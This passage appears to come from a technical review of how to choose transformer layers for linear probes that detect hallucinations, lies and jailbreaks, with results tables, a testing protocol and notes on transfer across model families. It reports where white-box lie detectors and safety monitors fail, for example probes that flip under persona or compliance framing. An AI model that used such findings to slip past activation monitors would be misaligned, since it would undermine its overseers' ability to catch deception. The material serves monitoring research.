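| Best layer (oracle) | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| One quarter up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

The middle layer loses only 0.011 on average, while the last layer does no better than a random one.

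These numbers also suggest that, on these tasks, a short list of four layers chosen by similarity could beat an evenly spaced list by at most about 0.011. If we had probed only the layers at one quarter, one half, three quarters and the top, and used validation data to choose among them, the result should have been at least about as good as always taking the middle layer, and so no more than about 0.011 below the oracle.

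The best layer hardly depended on the dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B it was layer 18 for all three datasets, and in the other two models it varied by at most two layers. The probes transferred much less well. The direction from the average factual activation to the average hallucinated one was nearly unrelated between datasets, with an absolute cosine of about 0.12. Mistral probes that Lee and colleagues adapted to a new dataset with 500 examples had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. A layer chosen on one dataset may therefore suit another even when the probe needs retraining.

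The "mean shift" of the title is this difference between the two averages. A probe using only this direction scored 0.834, and removing the direction reduced the AUROC to 0.499. Yet the direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the activations. By the formula given earlier, a layer that added a feature of that size to a representation spanning about 50 directions would lower CKA only to 0.98.

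Lee and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on adjacent-layer similarity instead of activations. For each text, the inputs were the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths for every pair of adjacent layers. It scored 0.798. The amount of change between layers is evidently somewhat related to hallucination, but the activations at one good layer are far more informative.

### Averaging the best layers

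Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, scores every layer by five-fold cross-validation, trains a probe on each of the best five, and averages their predictions. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it chose layers 17 to 21. All five scored above 0.93 individually, and the best scored 0.943.

This is direct evidence that neighbouring layers near a peak can be almost interchangeable for a probe. The five-layer averages beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086. Lee and colleagues didn't measure CKA between these layers, though, so we can't tell from this result whether a similarity rule would have put them in one block.

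Other ways of combining layers did worse than LayerMix, which scored 0.954. Averaging the probes from all layers, or from five layers chosen for diversity, gave 0.944. Joining the activations from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way up into a single input gave 0.870, well below the middle layer alone. The joined input used the same penalty setting as a single layer, and, as explained earlier, joining layers makes the penalty weaker in effect. Anyone testing a short list should therefore state how the probe will use the layers and tune the penalty for that use.

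LayerMix beats the oracle layer by an average of 0.002. The difference was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations, but significance alone is little evidence of practical value. A rerun with stricter cross-validation changed the estimates by up to 0.010. That is five times the advantage over the oracle and about as large as the loss from using the middle layer, although Lee and colleagues call the change negligible.

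### When validation picks the wrong layer

A sweep finds the layer that works best on the validation data, which may share the training data's flaws. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained nine probes based on earlier work, plus one of their own, on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from its training set. This was usually a layer between 18 and 34, counting from 0, but for two of the probes it was layers 4 and 5.

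Both of these probes come from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The "instruction" probe is trained on true statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The statements are the same under both instructions, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting which instruction came before them, and an early layer may be enough to do this. The "self-description" probe is trained on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and telling those two words apart doesn't require a late layer either.

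Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose layers for these two probes by their performance on a separate role-play dataset. This gave layers 22 and 36, which they used in their main results. They tested both pairs of layers in five ways:

- **Different prompts:** the model gives true answers as a normal assistant and false ones as a character such as a flat-earther.
- **Same prompt:** the same answers, but all of them follow the character's prompt.
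- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer.
- **Compliance:** the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

The scores are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test | Instruction, layer 4 | Instruction, layer 22 | Self-description, layer 5 | Self-description, layer 36 |
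|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Same prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The early layer has the higher score in five of the ten comparisons. For the instruction probe, layer 4 also has the higher average, 0.536 against 0.523. But most of the early layers' scores are close to 0.5, so these layers score higher mainly because they contain little information about truth. The layer-22 probe's score of 0.170 is further from chance than 0.520, and means that the probe usually ranks the false answer higher, probably because it responds to whether the answer follows instructions. The self-description probe at layer 36 separates the answers perfectly on the persona-belief test, but in the wrong direction.

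Choosing a later layer therefore gave stronger readings but did not make either probe a reliable lie detector. The training data mattered more. Von Klinski and colleagues tested two other probes at the same token in layer 20, so comparing layers could not have revealed the difference between them. One, trained on plain true and false statements, scored 0.105 on the compliance test. Their own probe, trained on such statements and on questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer, scored 1.000.

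Matched pairs are a safer basis for choosing layers. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) chooses its detector's layer using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording, so differences in topic or style can't account for much of the separation between the two classes. The detector then uses that layer on other datasets.

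Even with good labels, the best layer may change with the data. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained probes on 15 vision models with clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. The more severe the corruption was, the earlier the best layer was. They didn't repeat this experiment with language models, but the result is a good reason to include unfamiliar data when testing a short list.

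### A test protocol

As in the comparison proposed earlier, all the selection rules can use the same table of validation and test scores for every layer.

1. Set aside the test data first. Keep all versions of the same source text together, so that a near-copy of a test example can't appear in training.
2. Draw up the short list without using the test texts, even unlabelled.
3. Train a probe at every layer on several random splits of the remaining data, and tune the penalty separately for each layer.
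4. For each short list, find the layer with the best validation score and look up its test score. Do the same for the full sweep.
5. Average over the splits and put an interval around the difference between any two lists.
6. Repeat with another prompt template, other readouts and a shifted test set.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, followed much of this procedure. Their probes detect when the available tools conflict with the tool a model would choose by habit. They had 1,200 queries, each in several versions, and fixed 240 as the test set. They randomly split the other 960 five times, into 720 for training and 240 for validation. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the chosen layer ranged from 17 to 21 across the five splits, and they used the median, 19. Accuracy fell to about chance, as it should, when they shuffled the labels.

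If several layers were within 0.2 percentage points of the best accuracy, Qi and colleagues took the earliest. With two versions of most queries, 0.2 points is about one validation example, so this tolerance is too small to identify real ties. A better method would count layers as tied when their difference is within its standard error, and would set the tie-breaking rule in advance. Taking the earliest layer is reasonable when results on the shifted test agree, but it also helped to select layers 4 and 5 in the lie-detector study.

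We can compute the interval with a paired bootstrap. We draw test examples at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set, then compute both AUROCs on that draw and record the difference. We repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If the test set contains several versions of one text, we draw all of its versions together as a group. Repeated examples raise CKA, as explained earlier, but they are not a problem here, because AUROC compares only positives with negatives and two copies of an example have the same label.

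Testing both layers on the same examples makes the comparison much more precise. With 5,000 balanced test examples and AUROCs near 0.85, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.0055. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of 0.0035, compared with 0.0078 for two separate test sets.

The readouts in the sixth step should include different places within a layer. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight such places in nine language models, using 24 text-classification tasks and averaging over tokens. At 60% of the model's depth, probes on the normalised copy of the residual stream, taken between attention and the MLP, were about two percentage points more accurate than probes on the stream after the MLP. Moving a residual-stream probe from the last layer to 60% depth gained only half a point on average. The effect of location is larger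 than the earlier studies of attention and MLP outputs would suggest, possibly because normalising each token first stops a few very long vectors from dominating the average. Odonnat and colleagues chose both the location and the 60% figure after seeing the test results, so the advantage on new tasks may be smaller.

A test on shifted data should also distinguish a bad layer from a bad probe. Lee and colleagues took the mean-shift direction from their paired answers and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for the best layer on the paired answers. The direction failed on these answers, but the layer might still have been a good one. To find out, we can retrain the probe at every layer on part of the shifted data and compare the originally chosen layer with the new best.

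### Which lists to compare

Evenly spaced layers and a fixed middle layer remain the main baselines. In a 32-layer model, a selection of every eighth layer can start at any layer from 1 to 8, so the evenly spaced baseline should be the average over all eight starting points. Otherwise a lucky or unlucky starting point could decide the result.

Random lists show how easy the task is. There are only 35,960 ways to choose four layers from 32, so a program can look up the result for each in the table without further training. If a third of the random lists do at least as well as the similarity list, the similarity list's success could easily be luck. When the similarity rule leaves out the first and last layers, the random lists should too, which leaves 27,405 possible lists.

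In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, a random list of four layers includes at least one of the five best on TruthfulQA 57% of the time. A list of every seventh layer includes at least one of them for five of the seven possible starting points, or 71%.

### A budget for a 32-layer model

In this example, the model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and we store each number in two bytes. We have 5,000 examples for training and validation, 5,000 for testing, and 5,000 from a shifted source. Trying every combination of two prompt templates, three single-token readouts and five random splits requires 30 sweeps, each taking about half a minute by the timings above.

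| | All 32 layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Texts run through the language model | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Storage, three single-token readouts | 23.6 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Storage, all tokens at 500 per text | 3.9 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Probe training | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| A log of one million texts, all tokens | 131 TB | 16 TB |

For a single task with single-token readouts, the short list would save 13 minutes and about 21 GB, but testing it requires all 32 layers, so it saves nothing until somebody reuses it. Someone with only one task is better off running the sweep and keeping the best layer, without making a short list. In the last row, however, dropping 28 layers would save 115 TB for every million texts, which easily justifies a careful test beforehand.

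### What would justify dropping 28 layers

The largest acceptable loss should be chosen before looking at the results. A loss of 0.01 AUROC is a reasonable limit for many monitors. If a monitor must work at a very low false-alarm rate, the limit should instead be on the drop in the share of attacks caught at that rate.

The other 28 layers can be dropped if the whole 95% interval for the short list's score minus the full sweep's score lies above −0.01. This should hold on both the ordinary and shifted test sets, for every template and readout that the monitor might use. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a small test set can give an interval wide enough to include large losses too. With 5,000 test examples and the standard error of 0.0035 given above, the interval extends about 0.007 either side of the measured difference, so the short list passes if its measured loss is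 below 0.003.

Passing on one task justifies the short list only for that task. If the stored layers will be used for tasks that don't exist yet, the list should also pass on several tasks that weren't used to choose it, including some where probe performance peaks in a narrow range of layers.

The similarity rule deserves credit only if its list also beats the evenly spaced lists and the interval for that difference excludes zero. If the evenly spaced lists also pass the first test and the similarity list doesn't beat them, the 28 layers can still be dropped, but measuring similarity was unnecessary.

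## Whether a selection carries over to other model families

A short list of layers that passes tests on one model may fail on another. Someone who switches models could try to reuse the layer numbers, the relative depths (each layer's index divided by the number of layers), the positions of the transitions, or only the procedure that produced the list. One of these can carry over without the others, for example when two models process a text in the same order of stages but differ in how many layers each stage takes.

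### Which layers of different models resemble each other

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the layers of 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same 2,048 web texts and saved the last token's residual stream after every layer. For pairs of layers from different models, they computed the neighbour overlap described earlier, using each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. The models can differ in width and coordinates because the overlap depends only on which texts are neighbours. Two unrelated layers would have an overlap of about 0.5%.

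For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Many of the neighbours at the earlier layers were texts that ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, so a probe doesn't necessarily need the features that two models share.

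Every pair of models showed the same pattern, with higher overlap between layers at corresponding depths. To test it, Wolfram and Schein compared the average overlap inside a diagonal band with the average outside it. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, the band pairs layer $i$ of the deeper model with layer $j$ of the shallower one whenever

$$j \le i \le j + n - m.$$

An ordinary t-test would exaggerate the significance because adjacent layers have similar scores. Instead, the researchers built 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix from randomly drawn 5 × 5 blocks, which keeps the local similarity but destroys the overall arrangement, and counted how often a scrambled matrix had as large a difference as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks.

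This is strong evidence that models go through similar representations in a similar order, but the match can be loose. For Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80, the band pairs each Mistral layer with 49 Llama layers. Mistral's layer 16 counts as matched with any Llama layer from 16 to 64, or from 20% to 80% of the way up. The match in the ice-climbing example is also inexact, since layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way up and layer 20 of 42 is 48%.

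The 24 models are also not fully independent, since they come from five developers and nine are versions of Llama 3. But 216 of the 276 pairs combine models from different developers, and all of those pass the test too, so a common origin can't explain the whole pattern.

How well layers match between two models also depends on the text. When one model read English and the other read the German translation, only a weak diagonal remained. The diagonal disappeared on random strings of characters, because early and late layers in all the models grouped the strings by their last few characters. Anyone matching layers between two models should therefore use texts like those the probe will run on.

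### Layer number or relative depth

Wolfram and Schein found that the most similar layers of two models usually lie at roughly proportional depths. But when the models differ greatly in size, the first 15 to 20 layers match almost one to one, and the middle of the larger model corresponds to only a few layers of the smaller one. Layer 15 is 47% of the way up Mistral-7B but only 19% of the way up Llama-3.1-70B. Matching by relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 15 with about layer 38 of Llama, although the closest match is probably near layer 15. A mapping that keeps the layer number for the early layers and stretches after that may therefore work better than matching by layer number or relative depth alone.

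The lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues trained on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B are consistent with this. Most did best on validation data between about 24% and 44% of the way up the model, lower than the best depths in many smaller models. But the difference in depth could also be due to the different task.

Lee and colleagues found the best layer for a hallucination probe in three models on each of three datasets. This is more direct evidence than neighbour overlap, which doesn't show where a probe works best. The table adds the relative depths.

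| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 (44%) | 12 (38%) | 13 (41%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 (50%) | 14 (44%) | 14 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) |

Llama and Mistral have the same number of layers, and their best layers are never more than two apart. Qwen has fewer layers but a deeper best layer, so matching layers by relative depth instead of layer number makes the disagreement worse. On TruthfulQA, Llama's best layer is 14. Layer 14 in Qwen is four short of Qwen's best layer, and the layer at the same relative depth, layer 12, is six short. Scores near the peak are so close that a difference of one layer may be noise, but Qwen's best layer was deeper than Llama's and Mistral's on all three datasets, so the difference between Qwen and the other two is probably real.

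Missing the best layer by this much may reduce AUROC only slightly. On TruthfulQA, always taking the middle layer lowered the average AUROC by 0.016. Mistral's middle layer, layer 16, is also its best, so the loss must come from Llama and Qwen, whose middle layers are two and four layers from their best. The loss for those two models averages about 0.024, which could be acceptable in a detector's first trial but exceeds the limit of 0.01 suggested earlier for dropping layers.

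### Where the transitions fall

Liu and colleagues found that the positions of change points in chat models depend more on the model than on the dataset. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation changed noticeably between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15 on every dataset they tried, including general instructions, mathematics and science questions. On the same dataset, the pattern of change across layers was clearly different in other models.

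Most of this evidence is in plots, but Liu and colleagues report numbers for their layer-restoration test, described earlier. For each model, they ranked the layers by the resulting test loss on each of five datasets. The average rank correlation between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 across models. The pattern differed between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both have 32 layers, so layer count can't be the only reason models differ. A broad trend over depth could explain much of the agreement between datasets, so checking the transitions on each kind of text is still worthwhile.

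These findings don't contradict Wolfram and Schein's. Two models can go through the same sequence of representations at different speeds. Suppose one layer of a small model lowers the cosine similarity to 0.81, and a larger model spreads the same change over five layers. If all five steps go in the same direction, each covers a fifth of the angle:

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\arccos 0.81\Big) = 0.992.$$

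If the steps are unrelated, the cosines multiply and each step has a similarity of about 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 would then detect a transition in the small model but not in the large one, although the total change is the same in both.

The two studies also used different scores. Liu and colleagues showed that a dip in CKA can come from changes in two or three principal components, while neighbour overlap depends on which texts are closest together. Models might share most of their local geometry but differ in those few components.

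The transitions described earlier also vary widely in position. The sharpest drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B came about 11% of the way up. The transition in the 12-layer masked diffusion model was at 42%, the one in Qwen3-4B at 44%, and a boundary in SmolVLM-256M at 77%. The researchers used different texts and readouts, so some of this variation may come from the measurements. Still, it would be unwise to apply one model's boundary to another model without measuring it there.

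### The task, the readout and the training objective

Batra and colleagues, who introduced the Stable Geometry Index, also surveyed where probes work best in 25 models. They found the best layer for each combination of model, dataset, readout and probe type they tested, 617 in all. The table shows how many of these layers fell in the bottom, middle and top thirds of the model.

| Readout | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
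|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Classifier token (CLS) | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence pair | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

Batra and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens captures evidence already present at individual words, while the classifier token accumulates it only in later layers.

The comparison mixes the effect of readout with that of task, because averaging over tokens was used only for single-text classification. But the readout matters even among the classification results, where the best layer was in the bottom third in 88 of 144 cases (61%) with averaging and in only 33 of 143 (23%) with the other readouts.

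The difference is larger when the comparison is limited to sentence-embedding models with an encoder-decoder design. Their median best layer for classification was 8% of the way up when the probe averaged over tokens and 83% when it read the last token, though each readout had only 12 results. Someone who changes the readout should choose the layer again, even if the model stays the same.

The best layer also varied with the task. It was in the bottom third for 42% of classification results but only 13% of results on judging the similarity of two texts. Models trained to fill in missing stretches of text, such as T5, always had their best classification layer in the bottom third.

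The median relative depth of the best layer was 0.17 for encoder-decoders, 0.54 for decoders, 0.73 for encoders and 0.92 for sentence-embedding models. The encoder-decoder median is a poor default for any one case, because the middle half of those results runs from 0.08 to 0.83.

The decoder figure needs the most caution because most readers will want to probe a decoder. It comes from four small models tested on multiple-choice questions. Across all architectures, the best layers for those questions were split almost equally among the bottom, middle and top thirds of the network, as we would expect if depth made no difference. In every group of decoder results, some layer in the bottom third scored within 0.01 of the best. This result could mean that layers across a broad range of depths work well, or that small models do little better than guess on this test at any layer.

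### Instruction tuning and other architectures

A chat model is usually a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions. Wolfram and Schein found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched closely at all depths on ordinary web text, but that their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following. An early or middle layer chosen on the base model is therefore more likely to suit the instruction-tuned version than a layer near the top. A comparison on web text could miss this difference, which matters for a chatbot monitor because its inputs include instructions.

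The best hallucination probes in Lee and colleagues' experiments were at least as good after instruction tuning. Averaged over the three datasets, the oracle layer's AUROC rose by 0.008 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.006 for Mistral-7B and less than 0.001 for Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes could still detect hallucinations after tuning, but these scores don't show whether the best layer changed.

As described earlier, change points predicted the effects of fine-tuning in the chat version of Llama-2-7B but not in the base version. Chat training could have moved either the change points or the layers that fine-tuning affects, so we can't assume that a base model's change points stay the same after chat training.

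Wolfram and Schein's 24 models include two with unusual designs. Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs in a layer. Falcon Mamba 7B is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both matched every other model significantly by the same test. But Falcon Mamba has 64 layers, so in a comparison with a 32-layer model, the band covers more than half of the matrix. The only state-space model in Batra and colleagues' survey, Mamba-130M, had a median best depth of 0.67 across eight results, but one model isn't enough to establish a general rule.

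Neither model is a hybrid, which combines attention layers with layers of another kind. In a hybrid, the similarity curve might dip wherever the layer type changes, and a threshold rule would then find boundaries that reflect the architecture more than the information in the residual stream. Marking each layer's type on the curve would show whether this happens. In a mixture-of-experts model, texts that use different experts receive different updates, so the sample should include the full range of texts the probe will be used on.

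### Reusing the procedure

A layer sweep does not assume where the best layer lies, so there is good reason to expect it to work on a new model. Lee and colleagues tested their five-layer method, LayerMix, on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, and fell short by only 0.001 in each of the other three. The models came from only three families, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and averaging five probes gives LayerMix an advantage over any single layer. Still, the results are good evidence that the same procedure, given labelled data, can find useful layers in models of very different sizes.

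Label-free procedures are less consistent. Using the same formula, the Stable Geometry Index beat the last layer by an average of 6.51 percentage points on encoder-decoders and 2.33 on sentence-embedding models, but the gain on decoders reported earlier was much smaller. Some rules also have settings that depend on the model, such as the window that Wang and colleagues used to find the first effective peak. A threshold on adjacent similarity has the same problem, because the amount of change between adjacent layers depends partly on how many layers the model has.

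### Moving a layer choice and moving a probe

A layer choice can carry over even when the probe trained there doesn't. Suppose a layer of the new model is an exact rotated copy of a layer of the old one, so that $h' = Qh$. A new probe on that layer would do as well as the old one did. But if we apply the old weights $w$ directly, we get

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot Qh = (Q^\top w)\cdot h,$$

which is the score of a different probe. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between $w$ and $Q^\top w$ is about 0.012, so the old probe is nearly useless. If the new model's vectors have a different length, we can't apply the old weights at all.

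One way around this is to describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Rotation leaves these similarities unchanged, because $Qh\cdot Qa = h\cdot a$. Once each model has processed the anchors, a probe trained on the similarities can run on any of the models. This works only to the extent that the models arrange texts in similar ways.

### How cross-family probes handle depth

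Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 anchors to compare directions for properties such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment in five model families. They chose one layer per model, from a grid running from one eighth to seven eighths of its depth, based on how well the directions for each property agreed across families.

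This choice is reasonable for studying what models have in common, but it doesn't necessarily find the best layer for a probe. It also makes the reported agreement higher than it would be at layers chosen in advance. Measuring a model's agreement requires running labelled examples through it. Kim and Han describe the search as applying to each model, so they seem to have used labelled examples to choose the held-out model's layer, though not to obtain the transferred direction.

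At the chosen layers, the directions for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma's average with the other four was only 0.19. Probes trained on the other families had an average AUROC of 0.95 when tested on Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi. On Gemma, AUROC was 0.97 for mathematics but 0.56 for scientific reasoning and 0.59 for emotion.

Some of the properties are easy to detect for the wrong reason. The toxicity examples, for instance, contrast toxic online comments with news articles, so a probe could succeed by recognising the type of text. Emotion is a harder test because both classes, anger and joy, come from one dataset. Probes for emotion still averaged an AUROC of 0.77, even without Gemma.

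Gemma is a surprising exception here, since Wolfram and Schein found clear matches between Gemma and the other families. Their nearest-neighbour comparison depends only on which texts are most similar, while the anchor method uses the sizes of all the similarities, which a few dominant dimensions could distort. The chosen layer could also be a poor match. Repeating the comparison with standardised activations at several depths would help separate these explanations.

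In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) join the activations from all layers into one long vector instead of choosing a layer. They measure the angle between this vector and each anchor's vector, so the probe has one input per anchor, however many layers the model has.

This doesn't give every depth equal influence. Write $g$ and $g'$ for the joined vectors of two texts, and $h_l$ and $h'_l$ for their parts from layer $l$. Then

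$$\cos(g,g') = \sum_l \frac{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h'_l\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}\,\cos(h_l,h'_l),$$

so layers with longer vectors count for more. In the earlier example, where each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the top half of a 32-layer model gets 74% of the weight. A model whose stream grows faster would give its late layers even more. Rescaling each layer to the same average length before joining them would remove this effect, though a long run of similar layers would still count many times.

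The table gives AUROCs from three of Bakker and Louizos's two-choice trivia tests, where the probe predicts which answer is correct, and two safety tests, where it predicts whether the model's response is unsafe. The standard probe reads one layer, 80% of the way up the model. For the transferred probe, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, without using labels from the target.

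| Dataset | Standard probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, transferred | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |

The last column compares the transferred anchor probe with the one trained on the target model, after subtracting 0.5 from each score. Transfer worked almost perfectly on MMLU and SciQ, but on TruthfulQA the probe lost two fifths of its advantage over chance. An anchor probe trained on the target model reached 0.891 on TruthfulQA, so the information was present in that model, but the old decision rule did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the above-chance score on average, but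 a probe can still fail on the property a user needs to measure when the average is high.

These six models also came only from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. That range is useful to practitioners, but Kim and Han's results for Gemma suggest testing any new family separately.

### What to keep and what to measure again

How much we can reuse for a new model depends partly on what the labels describe. If they describe the text, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful, they remain valid, and we can run the same texts through the new model and repeat the layer sweep. We need to collect new labels if they describe the model's own behaviour, such as its wrong answers, because the new model will make different mistakes.

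| Item | On a new model |
|---|---|
| Texts, code and acceptance limits | Reuse |
| Labels for a property of the text | Reuse |
| Labels for the model's own behaviour | Collect again |
| Readout | Keep the rule, but check which token it selects |
| Layer number or relative depth | Use only as a starting point |
| Similarity curve and transitions | Measure again |
| Probe weights and cut-off | Retrain and reset |

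The readout needs checking because chat templates differ. The last prompt token may be a line break in one model and a special marker in another.

If labels aren't available yet, we can match the old short list to the new model by neighbour overlap. We run both models over the same 2,000 or so texts, compare each layer on the old list with every layer of the new model, and take the closest match. Saving the activations at one token position per text from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would take less than 1 GB. This would handle differences in the number of layers better than copying a layer number or relative depth, but the method is untested, and two layers with similar neighbours may still differ in how easily a probe can read a particular label.

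It is therefore safer to store a few evenly spaced layers as well as the matched ones until labels arrive. In Qwen2.5-7B, storing every seventh layer would keep layers 7, 14, 21 and 28. The best layer for probing hallucination, 18, would then be three layers from a stored one even if the match with Llama had selected layer 12.
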